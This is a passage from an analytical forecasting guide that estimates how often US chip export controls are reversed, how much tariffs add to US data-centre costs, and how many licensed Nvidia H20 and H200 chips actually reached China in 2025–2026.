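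Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had standing permissions to bring American tools into their Chinese fabs. BIS withdrew these from 31 December 2025 and has not restored them, but it then granted annual licences. In October 2026 Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two Korean companies were upgrading their Chinese plants to make more advanced memory. Commerce had said in August 2025 that it would not license upgrades. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) reports that officials were holding up tools that SK Hynix wanted for empty floor space in its Dalian plant while negotiating a 2027 licence for maintenance there. The retreat is partial because the companies can keep the plants running but must apply for permission every year.

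BIS issued the 50% affiliates rule on 29 September 2025 to stop listed companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries, then suspended it from 10 November as part of the truce with China. In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, after which the rule returns automatically unless BIS acts again.

### China's countermeasures

China mines and refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets and optics of chip-making machines. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which some chips contain. Beijing has restricted exports of all of these, and the timing suggests retaliation.

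| Chinese measure | Announced | Shortly after | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | 3 Dec 2024 | US controls of 2 Dec | Suspended to 27 Jan 2027, except for military users |
| Licences for seven rare earths | 4 Apr 2025 | US tariffs of 2 Apr | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 US organisations | 4 Apr 2025 | US tariffs of 2 Apr | Suspended until about 10 Jan 2027 |
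| Wider rare-earth controls, reaching goods made abroad | 9 Oct 2025 | Affiliates rule of 29 Sep | Suspended to 10 Jan 2027 |

China's suspensions left some of its export controls in force. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on sales to American military users never lapsed. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April 2025 controls on seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets, never lapsed either. The pause covers only the October additions: five more rare earths, some processing technology and equipment, and some battery and graphite materials.

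China extended all three of its suspensions by only two months, although those of the October controls and the metals ban had initially lasted a year. It made the first two extensions on 9 November, the day BIS extended its own stay, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). On 24 November China extended the suspension of its metals ban, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026).

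These January deadlines are best treated as one event, because if the truce fails, the affiliates rule and the rare-earth controls will probably return together. Multiplying a separate probability for each measure would make a joint return look far too unlikely. For the same reason, the reversal rate below, which describes the US government's behaviour, excludes the Chinese measures.

### From counts to a monthly rate

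The simplest method assumes that a measure faces the same risk of reversal every month. If the monthly rate is λ, the share of measures still standing after *t* months is e^(−λ*t*), so λ = −ln(share standing)/*t*. If a government reverses 6 of 15 measures within a year, 60% are still standing and the rate is −ln(0.6)/12, or about 4.3% a month. Dividing the 40% reversed by 12 would give 3.3%, which is too low because fewer measures remain to be reversed as the year goes on.

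Of the 17 tightening measures in the record, 14 took effect at least a year before 5 December 2026. The government reversed six of them within a year: the ZTE order, the Diffusion Rule, the server tariff, the H20 letter, the design-software letters and the affiliates rule. The other eight are 57% of the 14, so the reversal rate is −ln(8/14)/12, about 4.7% a month.

Fourteen cases are too few to estimate that figure precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of reversal within a year runs from 18% to 71%, or from 1.6% to 10.4% in monthly terms. If the true chance were 18%, six or more reversals in 14 cases would occur about one time in 40, and if it were 71%, six or fewer would be equally rare.

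The calculation leaves out the three newest measures. To include them, the forecaster adds up the months each measure was in force during its first year, up to its reversal or 5 December 2026. The ZTE order contributes 2.9 months, the Huawei listing 12 and the remote-access rule half a month. Dividing six reversals by 132 measure-months gives a reversal rate of 4.6% a month, with an interval of 1.7% to 9.9%. The two methods give consistent results, but the second uses all the evidence and makes periods easy to compare.

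| Measures that took effect in | Number | Reversals in first year | Measure-months | Monthly rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 8 | 1 | 87 | 1.2% | 0.03–6.4% |
| 2025–2026 | 9 | 5 | 45 | 11.2% | 3.6–26% |
| All years | 17 | 6 | 132 | 4.6% | 1.7–9.9% |

### Whether the two periods belong together

The later rate is nearly ten times the earlier one, though the intervals overlap. The later period has 34% of the measure-months, so if the true rate never changed, each reversal had a 34% chance of falling in that period. The probability that at least five of the six reversals would fall there by chance is about 2%.

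This is fairly good evidence against pooling, but it is weaker than it looks because anyone who draws the dividing line at January 2025 already knows that many reversals followed. The reversals also aren't independent, since the H20 and design-software decisions both came during the trade talks of mid-2025. Counting those two as one raises the probability to about 5%. The president alone doesn't explain the difference, since Trump was also in office for the five measures of 2018 to 2020, and the government reversed only ZTE's in the first year.

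For a new measure under the current administration, a reversal rate of 11% a month is a better starting point than the pooled rate of 4.6%, though its interval is wide. If constant, the 11% rate implies a 74% chance of reversal within a year, compared with 42% for the pooled rate.

A measure's age also matters. All six reversals came within about four months of the measure's start. The 17 measures spent 54 measure-months in that early window, so the reversal rate there was 11% a month. They spent another 78 measure-months in the rest of their first year, with no reversals. Over the measures' entire lives, including the H200 retreat, the government reversed seven in roughly 500 measure-months, or 1.4% a month. The 11% rate is too high for the October 2022 controls, which have stood for four years. The November 2026 remote-access rule is still in the early window, so the 11% rate implies about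 a 36% chance of substantial reversal by late March 2027. There are too few cases to estimate a separate rate for each combination of period and age.

### How coding errors move the rate

Famous events are easy to find, and they are famous partly because the government reversed them. The table omits many quieter Entity List additions, such as the memory maker YMTC in December 2022 and the server maker Inspur in March 2023. Adding ten such listings would lower the rate for all years from 4.6% to 2.4% if none had been reversed in its first year. But some obscure measures do end quickly. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025) reported that BIS had removed one Chinese entity from the list around the time it suspended the affiliates rule, in a case involving the electronics distributor Arrow. The best remedy is to draw the sample from every relevant Federal Register notice and look up how each measure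 ended. That still misses letters to single companies, which become public only if someone discloses them.

Counting threats as reversed measures would instead bring the count to 8 of 16 and raise the rate from 4.7% to 5.8% a month. In August 2025 Trump announced a 100% tariff on chips, and in October he threatened export controls on all "critical software" from 1 November. Neither took effect in that form. Counting them would also make the forecast subtract chips for two measures that never stopped a shipment.

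The estimated rate of reversal depends most on how complete a reversal must be to count. Counting only full withdrawals gives three reversals (ZTE, the server tariff and the design-software letters) and a rate of 1.9% a month. Counting every partial retreat as well, including the Huawei licence and both sets of permissions for fabs in China, gives nine reversals and a rate of 9.3% a month. The choice of definition therefore changes the estimate about as much as sampling error does. It also changes forecasts of chip supply. Anyone who coded the Huawei licence of May 2019 as a full reversal would have predicted that the company's supply would recover, a year before it lost access to TSMC.

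## Estimating what tariffs add to the cost of data centres

A forecaster can estimate how much a tariff adds to the cost of a data centre by multiplying three numbers: the share of spending that goes on imported goods covered by the tariff, the tariff rate, and pass-through, which is the share of the tariff that ends up in the buyer's price. If covered imports make up 40% of the cost, the rate is 10% and sellers pass on all of it, the tariff adds 4%. The forecaster then has to estimate how much less companies will build at the higher cost.

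### CCIA's calculation

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) published a calculation of this kind in June 2026 and updated it in October. The CCIA lobbies to keep data centres exempt from tariffs, and its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which would pay much of any new tariff on servers.

*Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by CCIA's chief economist Trevor Wagener, explains the method. Servers, storage and networking take 78% of data-centre spending. The United States imports about 80% of that equipment, the midpoint of a World Trade Organization range of 70% to 90%. A tariff on chips and servers would therefore apply to about 62% of the cost of a data centre. If sellers passed the full tariff on to buyers, a 25% rate would raise the cost of building a data centre by 15.6% (0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25).

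The import share matters little here, since the two ends of the WTO range give 13.7% and 17.6%. The assumption that buyers bear the whole tariff is more doubtful. In standard tax theory, buyers bear *s*/(*s* + *d*) of a tax, where *s* and *d* are the percentage changes in supply and demand when the price changes by 1%. CCIA reasons that buyers have few alternatives to imported chips, which makes *d* small and raises the buyers' share. But the memory shortage makes *s* small too, which lowers their share. If *s* and *d* were equal, buyers would bear half and the tax would be 7.8%. Nvidia, with a gross margin of about 75%, could absorb some of the tariff, although it would have less reason to if it could sell the same chips abroad.

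The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, offers a second estimate, but CCIA paid for it. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* puts chips at 54% of data-centre cost and the imported share of US chips at 60%. On those figures, a 100% chip tariff would raise costs by 32%. CSIS instead reports 53%, or $1.44 trillion on a $2.7 trillion building programme, which would be correct only if the United States imported every chip. The published figure therefore overstates the increase by about two-thirds on CSIS's own inputs.

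### How much less companies would build

Wagener next assumes that a 15.6% tax would lead companies to cancel, postpone or move abroad about 20% of planned US construction. CCIA's largest numbers depend on this assumption, for which it has the least evidence.

| Type of builder | Share of planned building | Assumed cut | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers, which pay from their own cash | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
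| Independent developers and AI cloud firms, which mostly borrow | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Others | 10% | 20% | 2 points |

In June, CCIA applied the 20% to $2.25 trillion of planned investment and estimated that $450 billion was at risk. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), the October update, estimates that about $900 billion is at risk for 2027 to 2031. If CCIA kept the 20%, it now assumes about $4.5 trillion of planned investment. The estimate doubled because planned investment grew, and CCIA gives no new evidence about how builders react to prices.

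Most of the cut comes from the independent developers. CCIA argues that these developers expect annual returns on equity of 11% to 19%, and that the tariff would eliminate them. A simple example supports this if rents stay fixed. If a developer spends $100 million, borrows $70 million of it at 8% over five years, and wants a 15% return on the rest, it needs about $26.5 million a year after running costs. If the tariff raises the price to $115.6 million and the developer still borrows 70%, the same income no longer repays the owners' investment. Raising income by 15.6% would restore the 15% return. All builders in the United States would face the same tariff, so they could probably raise rents while compute is scarce.

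CCIA says that suppliers cannot keep up with demand for data-centre inputs. In a shortage, another buyer takes the chips that one developer gives up, so a 20% fall in building is hard to reconcile with CCIA's description of the market.

CCIA's milder scenarios have a similar problem. It assumes that a 6.2% tax would stop about 10% of building, and its figures for a 1.9% tax imply about 3.6%. For each percentage point of tax, building therefore falls by 1.3% at the highest rate, 1.6% at 6.2% and 1.9% at the lowest. If developers face a cliff, smaller taxes should stop proportionately less building, not more.

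Some economic evidence suggests that buyers respond strongly to higher prices. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites a finding that a 1% rise in the price of computing and communications goods cuts purchases by 1.3%, which is almost the same as CCIA's ratio. However, the finding describes ordinary businesses and consumers buying computers and phones, and a handful of companies racing to build AI may be much less sensitive to price. ITIF's earlier *Short-Circuited* (2025) was more cautious, citing the 1.3% figure but using a lower one.

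If prices rise 15.6%, a company with a fixed budget can buy 13.5% less. CCIA's 20% fall in purchases therefore assumes that companies would cut their total spending, tariff included, by about 7.5%. The table applies smaller cuts in purchases to the same 15.6% tax and $4.5 trillion.

| Assumed response | Fall in US building | Investment at risk, 2027–2031 |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA's assumption | 20% | $900 billion |
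| Companies keep their budgets fixed | 13.5% | $610 billion |
| Independent developers cut 10%, like hyperscalers | 11% | $495 billion |
| Building falls 0.5% for each 1% rise in cost | 7.8% | $350 billion |
| Building falls 0.25% for each 1% rise in cost | 3.9% | $175 billion |

For 2027, while memory chips are in short supply, the last two rows look more realistic than the first. A stronger response becomes plausible later, if chip supply catches up with demand and developers have to compete for tenants. "At risk" also includes data centres that companies would build in Canada or the Gulf instead. Moving them would reduce American compute but not the world's, so forecasters of AI progress should not subtract them.

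### The data-centre exemption

All of these figures are for a tariff that data centres do not pay. The general tariff announced in April 2025 exempted chips, but it was unclear whether this covered chips already inside servers until the government exempted servers nine days later. Fortune (2025) reported fears of cost increases of up to 30%. *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, from the economics newsletter Apricitas, reports that exempt imports of computers and parts had reached $34 billion a month by autumn. Importers had by then avoided about $9 billion in tariffs at the 10% base rate, or $19 billion at each country's own rate.

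Officials described the exemption as temporary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April 2025 that electronics tariffs would arrive in a month or two, and in August Trump said they would come within two weeks. Both deadlines passed without a tariff. CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout* estimates that the 100% chip tariff Trump threatened that August could have made AI servers up to 75% more expensive.

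The tariff that Trump signed on 14 January 2026 was much narrower. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) explains that the 25% rate applies only to logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, under three customs subheadings. The tariff exempts seven uses: repairs, research, startups, the public sector, consumer electronics, civil industry and data centres. According to CCIA, the data-centre exemption covers only sites above 100 megawatts, so it helps hyperscalers more than small operators.

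In the first half of 2026, the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units that paid little or no tariff, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. A 25% tariff on them would have come to about $36 billion, or $72 billion a year. CCIA's June calculation gave a similar figure, $70 billion a year, from quite different inputs, so its estimate of the tariff's direct cost deserves more trust than its estimate of lost investment.

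Trump labelled the January measure "Phase 1" and told Commerce to report by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips. That report was still unpublished in late August, when Politico wrote that the administration was considering a second round of tariffs that would cover servers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* summarises the plan, as described by eight unnamed sources. Lutnick favoured letting each company import chips duty-free up to a limit based on its promised US production. The January exemptions might not carry over.

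Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed part of this on 2 September. Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026) reported that he was preparing a "targeted" tariff that companies producing in the United States would not pay. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* called the same plan a broad tariff. Both descriptions could be accurate if the tariff covers many products but few companies pay it.

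As of 5 December, the January tariff and the data-centre exemption are both still in force, and the government has not announced a second phase. *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026) reports, from the annex to the notice, that USTR's November proposal would also not tax chips or servers from Taiwan. *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Mexico, the other large supplier of servers, has no proposed rate yet because its investigation is still open, and that USTR has not said when it will decide on the rest.

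### Why the exemption matters more than the rate

The next table uses CCIA's cost shares to compare possible designs for a second phase.

| Design | Added cost of a data centre |
|---|---|
| 25% on chips and servers, no exemption | 15.6% |
| 15% on chips and servers | 9.4% |
| 10% on chips and servers | 6.2% |
| 25%, with servers exempt | 4.7% |
| 25%, with data centres exempt | 0% |

Keeping the tariff at 25% but exempting servers saves builders more than cutting it to 10% on everything, because most AI chips enter the country already inside servers. CSIS estimates that, for the same reason, exempting chips but taxing the products that contain them would reduce the burden by only about 20%. CSIS also expects even a 100% tariff to add little to data-centre costs if it exempted companies that invest in US manufacturing, since TSMC, Nvidia and the hyperscalers would all qualify.

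Trade deals, like exemptions, reduce the cost of tariffs. *A Semi-semiconductor Tariff*, from the think tank American Action Forum, estimates that a 25% tariff on all chip imports, which is broader than the actual measure, would cost $31 billion a year before exemptions and trade deals and about $4 billion after them. The lower figure assumes that half of Taiwan's chips would enter tariff-free and the rest would face a 10% tariff, and that about 85% of Mexican goods would enter tariff-free under the North American trade agreement.

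In 2025 the United States imported $86 billion of servers from Taiwan and $80 billion from Mexico. If a second phase treated servers in the same way, the average rate on these imports would be about 4.4%, and tariffs would add 2.7% to the cost of a data centre instead of 15.6%. This is only one scenario, since the government might not extend these terms to servers. CCIA's figure is also a scenario, and it assumes that no trade deal lowers the rate and no company qualifies for relief. A forecaster therefore needs a separate probability for the loss of the exemption, and should give less attention to whether the headline rate will be 25% or 50%.

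### What importers actually paid

Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that the US government taxed imports for the AI boom lightly. US customs data sort imports by product, not by use, so they don't show which goods are for AI. In *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026), Waugh therefore used a language model to compare 18,364 ten-digit import codes with descriptions of American industries and rate each code's relevance to AI infrastructure as high, medium or low. The model rated 645 codes as highly relevant.

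Those goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Their value had grown 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for other goods. They faced an effective tariff of 4.5%, compared with 12.1% for other imports, and about 69% of them by value were on at least one exemption list. If the AI goods had been taxed at the same rate as other imports, their tariff would have been 7.6 points higher. Applied to CCIA's 62%, that difference would have added about 4.7% to the cost of a data centre.

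*Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) reports that Waugh got similar results after varying the instructions to the model and after trying a coarser sorting without one. The findings are therefore unlikely to depend on the wording of a prompt. Any sorting by code still has the problem that one code can cover goods for many uses. Refined copper, for example, counts as highly relevant and its import value rose 150%, but copper also goes into houses and cars, and some importers may have bought early for fear of a tariff.

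The growth figure combines price and quantity, as Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* points out. In CCIA's October update, for example, the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. Neither number measures compute, because a modern AI server does far more work than a 2019 machine. A forecaster should therefore estimate compute from chip sales and use the trade data only for the tariffs.

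The 4.5% average also covers very different goods. About half of AI-related imports are computing hardware, and the rest are mainly electrical, cooling and networking equipment. If the computing hardware had been tariff-free, the average tariff on the rest would have been about 9%.

The study cannshow how much the exemptions helped. Imports of AI goods began growing faster than other imports in early 2024, a year before the new tariffs, so the exemptions did not start the boom. Waugh thinks keeping the exemptions matters for the cost and pace of building data centres, but estimating that effect requires an assumption about how builders respond, as CCIA's calculation does.

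### Metals and electrical equipment

The government has taxed the steel, cables and cooling equipment around the chips more heavily than the chips themselves. Tariffs on steel and aluminium rose to 50% in 2025, and many copper products have faced a 50% tariff since 1 August 2025. Tariffs also apply to some finished goods that contain these metals. CSIS reports that a revision in April 2026 excluded accelerator boards and server racks, and that large backup generators and switchgear are not on the tariff list. Most of the tariff falls on structural steel and some cooling units, with less on insulated cables and transformer parts.

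According to CCIA's figures, everything except computing equipment makes up 22% of the cost of a data centre. If a quarter of that went on imported goods taxed at 50%, the tariffs would add about 2.8% to the total cost. The quarter is only an illustration, since Fortune (2025) found that the imported share of data-centre equipment is hard to determine. Tariffs can also raise the price of American-made parts, partly because these contain imported ones. CSIS notes that cooling systems made in the United States typically have 30% to 60% imported content. While the exemption for chips lasts, metals and equipment probably account for most of the cost that tariffs add to a large American data centre.

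Tariffs that add little to the cost of a data centre can cause long delays if they fall on transformers or cooling equipment, because chips cannot run without them. Apricitas argues that Trump is making the power shortage worse by exempting computers while taxing the equipment that utilities need to power them. US construction of power plants and grid equipment did stagnate in 2025, at around $150 billion a year, but the administration was also cancelling clean-energy projects, so we can't tell how much of the stagnation was due to tariffs.

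USTR's November proposal would widen this difference in treatment. 羅 found that power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers shipped separately from Taiwan would face a proposed 15% tariff unless they were for civil aircraft. The same parts would enter tariff-free inside a finished server. A company assembling servers in Texas would therefore pay a tariff that a company importing complete racks would avoid, which would give builders a reason to keep assembly abroad. Companies have until 5 January 2027 to ask USTR to change the list.

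## Estimating how export-control changes move chips between countries

Export controls change who may have a chip, unlike tariffs, which change what it costs. The most common mistake in estimating the effect of export controls is to assume that a change in the rules will change shipments. Even if the US government permits a sale, the chips may never arrive, because the buyer's government can refuse them or the seller can lose interest.

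A chip sold to China under licence goes through five stages. Nvidia or AMD asks BIS for permission to sell a number of chips to a named customer. BIS licenses some of them. Beijing decides whether the customer may import them. The seller ships them, and the customer installs them in a data centre. The number of chips that end up running can't exceed the number that got through any one stage, so a forecaster needs a dated figure for each stage.

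The evidence gets weaker between the licence application and the installation of the chips. Applications and licences are confidential unless Congress publishes them. Beijing's decisions mostly reach the public through unnamed sources. Sellers report sales in their quarterly accounts, but hardly anyone reports installation, which is usually assumed to take one or two quarters.

### The H20

The H20's peak rate of 8-bit operations is about 15% of the H100's, so it counts as about 0.15 H100-equivalents. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and it runs trained models much better than that figure suggests.

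On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and a few days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. According to its accounts, Nvidia had by then sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter. It could not ship another $2.5 billion and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. It also wrote off $4.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments, less than the $5.5 billion it had first warned of, because it could reuse some of the materials.

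These figures give a rough estimate of how many chips China lost. Dividing $4.6 billion by the 362,000 H20s that Epoch AI counts for the first quarter of 2025 gives a price of about $12,700 per chip, though the two figures cover slightly different quarters. At that price, the missing $10.5 billion would have bought about 830,000 chips, or 125,000 H100-equivalents, between April and late July.

In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. The deal was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control act forbids fees for licence applications. When Nvidia reported its results at the end of August, the government had not written the deal into a rule. Some customers had licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under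 them.

By then Beijing had turned against the H20. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied having built in. In August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia told suppliers to stop production. Nvidia's H20 sales from August to October came to about $50 million. A July forecast that added back the lost $8 billion a quarter would have been too high by a factor of about 160.

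### The H200

The H200 has the same peak processing rate as the H100, with more and faster memory, so each counts as one H100-equivalent. In December 2025 Trump said that the United States would allow sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share. This time the government collected its share as an import tariff, which avoids the problem of taxing exports. The chips go from TSMC in Taiwan to a testing laboratory in the United States, incur the 25% tariff on entry, and then continue to China.

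The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set export terms in January for chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200's TPP is about 15,800. In addition to the cap at half of a product's American shipments, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American users.

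The rule's case-by-case review applies only to customers inside China, and BIS still presumes denial of exports to Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Alibaba could therefore get H200s more easily in Hangzhou than in Malaysia.

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records that made it clearer how far the sales had got. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) gives the exact total as 879,868 chips in 21 applications as of 11 May. That total combines Nvidia's H200 with AMD's MI325X, a somewhat more powerful chip.

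Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would let China buy just under a million H200s. The companies had asked for more than three times that many, which was never realistic, and the approvals nearly reached the cap.

Almost none of the approved chips shipped for months. The records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). On 14 July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

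Beijing's import approvals were the tightest constraint. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because China had not approved large imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. The same report cites The Information, a technology publication, which wrote in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total.

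The next table compares each stage with China's stock of compute at the end of 2025, which was roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's figures. The sales row is based on $2.4 billion divided by $25,000 to $32,000 per chip, the 2024 price range in Epoch's sales model.

| Stage | Chips | Share of China's end-2025 compute |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by 11 May 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 170% |
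| Licensed by 11 May | 879,868 | 44% |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 | 30% |
| Beijing's possible total approvals | Under 200,000 | Under 10% |
| Sold, August to October | 75,000–96,000 | 4–5% |
| Delivered to each of several large firms | About 10,000 | 0.5% each |

The reported stockpile of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported revenue. At the same prices, those chips would be worth $15 billion to $19 billion, at least six times that revenue, and Kessler's testimony rules out large sales before July. Perhaps Nvidia or a distributor still owns most of the chips, or perhaps the unnamed sources exaggerated. Nvidia has mentioned only "limited shipments". Until better evidence appears, the stockpile is a reasonable guide to how many chips could enter China quickly if Beijing agreed, but revenue is a better guide to how many chips customers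 have bought.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's new interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. The licences remain valid, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said three days later that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed. The halt therefore doesn't count as a reversal of US policy, although it affects shipments the same way a ban would.

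Reports differ on what Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter excludes. AsiaOne quotes Kress as saying on the call that it leaves out licensed chips of the H200's generation. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) describes it as leaving out all Chinese data-centre revenue. The narrower reading is safer because it rests on Kress's own words. The difference matters because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker card that needs no such licence, worth over $35 billion at list price. These are orders, equivalent to the first row of the table, so a forecaster should discount them as heavily as the H200 requests.

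Tightening export controls affects sales much faster than loosening them. The H20 letter stopped sales at once. H200 sales took about seven months after the January rule to reach a significant size, and Nvidia says that review and licensing alone took more than half a year. Loosening the H20 controls never led to significant sales. Two cases are too few to estimate the delay precisely, but a forecast should assume that a new ban takes effect immediately and that a new permission takes two or three quarters, with a substantial chance that it leads to almost no sales.

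### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese developer can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre abroad. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by controlling the chips themselves. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

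"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster says this total applies to one data centre or to several linked ones that operate as one. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 300 of the newer Blackwell chips. OpenAI used about 2,300 times as much at the end of 2025. The rule therefore covers nearly any rental large enough to matter for training an advanced model.

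The restriction also applies after a chip is first sold. If a Malaysian company buys chips to serve local customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese firm, the new use needs a licence, even if the chips have since changed hands. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. This protects much of the ordinary business of Chinese shopping and social media companies.

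The 90-day deadline for data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold is 17 February 2027. Those that miss it may "face future export restrictions", so the immediate threat is to their next purchase of chips, while their existing machines can keep running. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been gentler in May, when it told legitimate data-centre operators in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they need not stop using chips they already had.

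The rule separately requires a licence for chips sent to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the seller reports the transaction, so American cloud companies can keep expanding their data centres in Johor or São Paulo while local and Chinese-owned competitors wait for permission.

The rule came out of a scandal over Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese firms. US investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and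 Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November 2026, after scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict the company, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid upsetting China. BIS released the rule on 16 November, as Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. Unusually for the agency, BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

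Based on the record since 2025, the rule has a 36% chance of being substantially reversed by late March 2027. Most reversals in that period came during trade talks, yet this rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The House has also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, so a retreat would provoke Congress. Both facts make a reversal less likely, and a better estimate is perhaps 25%. If the truce with China ended in January, the chance would fall further.

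The rule's effect on compute is much harder to estimate than its duration. Epoch's figures for Chinese ownership leave out the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, and Megaspeed's business gives only a rough idea of how much they rent. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion, but nobody has shown what share of the chips reached China. Adding Megaspeed's chips to Epoch's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would also risk counting some chips twice.

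### Working out one scenario

Suppose the truce collapses in January 2027 and Washington withdraws the H200 licences. Suppose too that Nvidia would otherwise have resumed shipments and that Beijing would have admitted 200,000 H200s in all. Customers have bought about 85,000, the middle of the range in the table above, so about 115,000 were still to come. The table below shows the extra compute, in H100-equivalents, that enters use in three cases.

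| | Licences stay | Licences end, Nvidia resells the stockpile elsewhere | Licences end, the stockpile stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 115,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 600,000 | 0 |
| Idle in Hong Kong | 485,000 | 0 | 600,000 |

China loses 115,000 H100-equivalents, about 6% of its compute at the end of 2025 and a smaller share of what it has now. An estimate based on the approvals would have put the loss at 880,000. If Nvidia resells the stockpile, the rest of the world gains 600,000, roughly one week of worldwide deliveries at the 2026 rate. In that case, the total compute in use worldwide rises, because the ban frees chips that Beijing was keeping idle.

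The result depends most on the assumption about Beijing. If China had been about to admit the whole stockpile, the same ban would deprive it of 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 30% of its end-2025 compute. If Nvidia had stopped for good in November, the ban would not reduce China's supply at all. A forecaster can give each case a probability and average the results, but should also report the cases separately, since the average is itself an unlikely outcome.

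Resale is also uncertain. Tang and Tran noted in February that American data centres were already retiring H200s, which suggests limited demand for them at full price. But the memory shortage has lasted all year, and companies that can't get new chips may buy older ones at a discount. In July the United States made it easier to export Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, which added another possible buyer.

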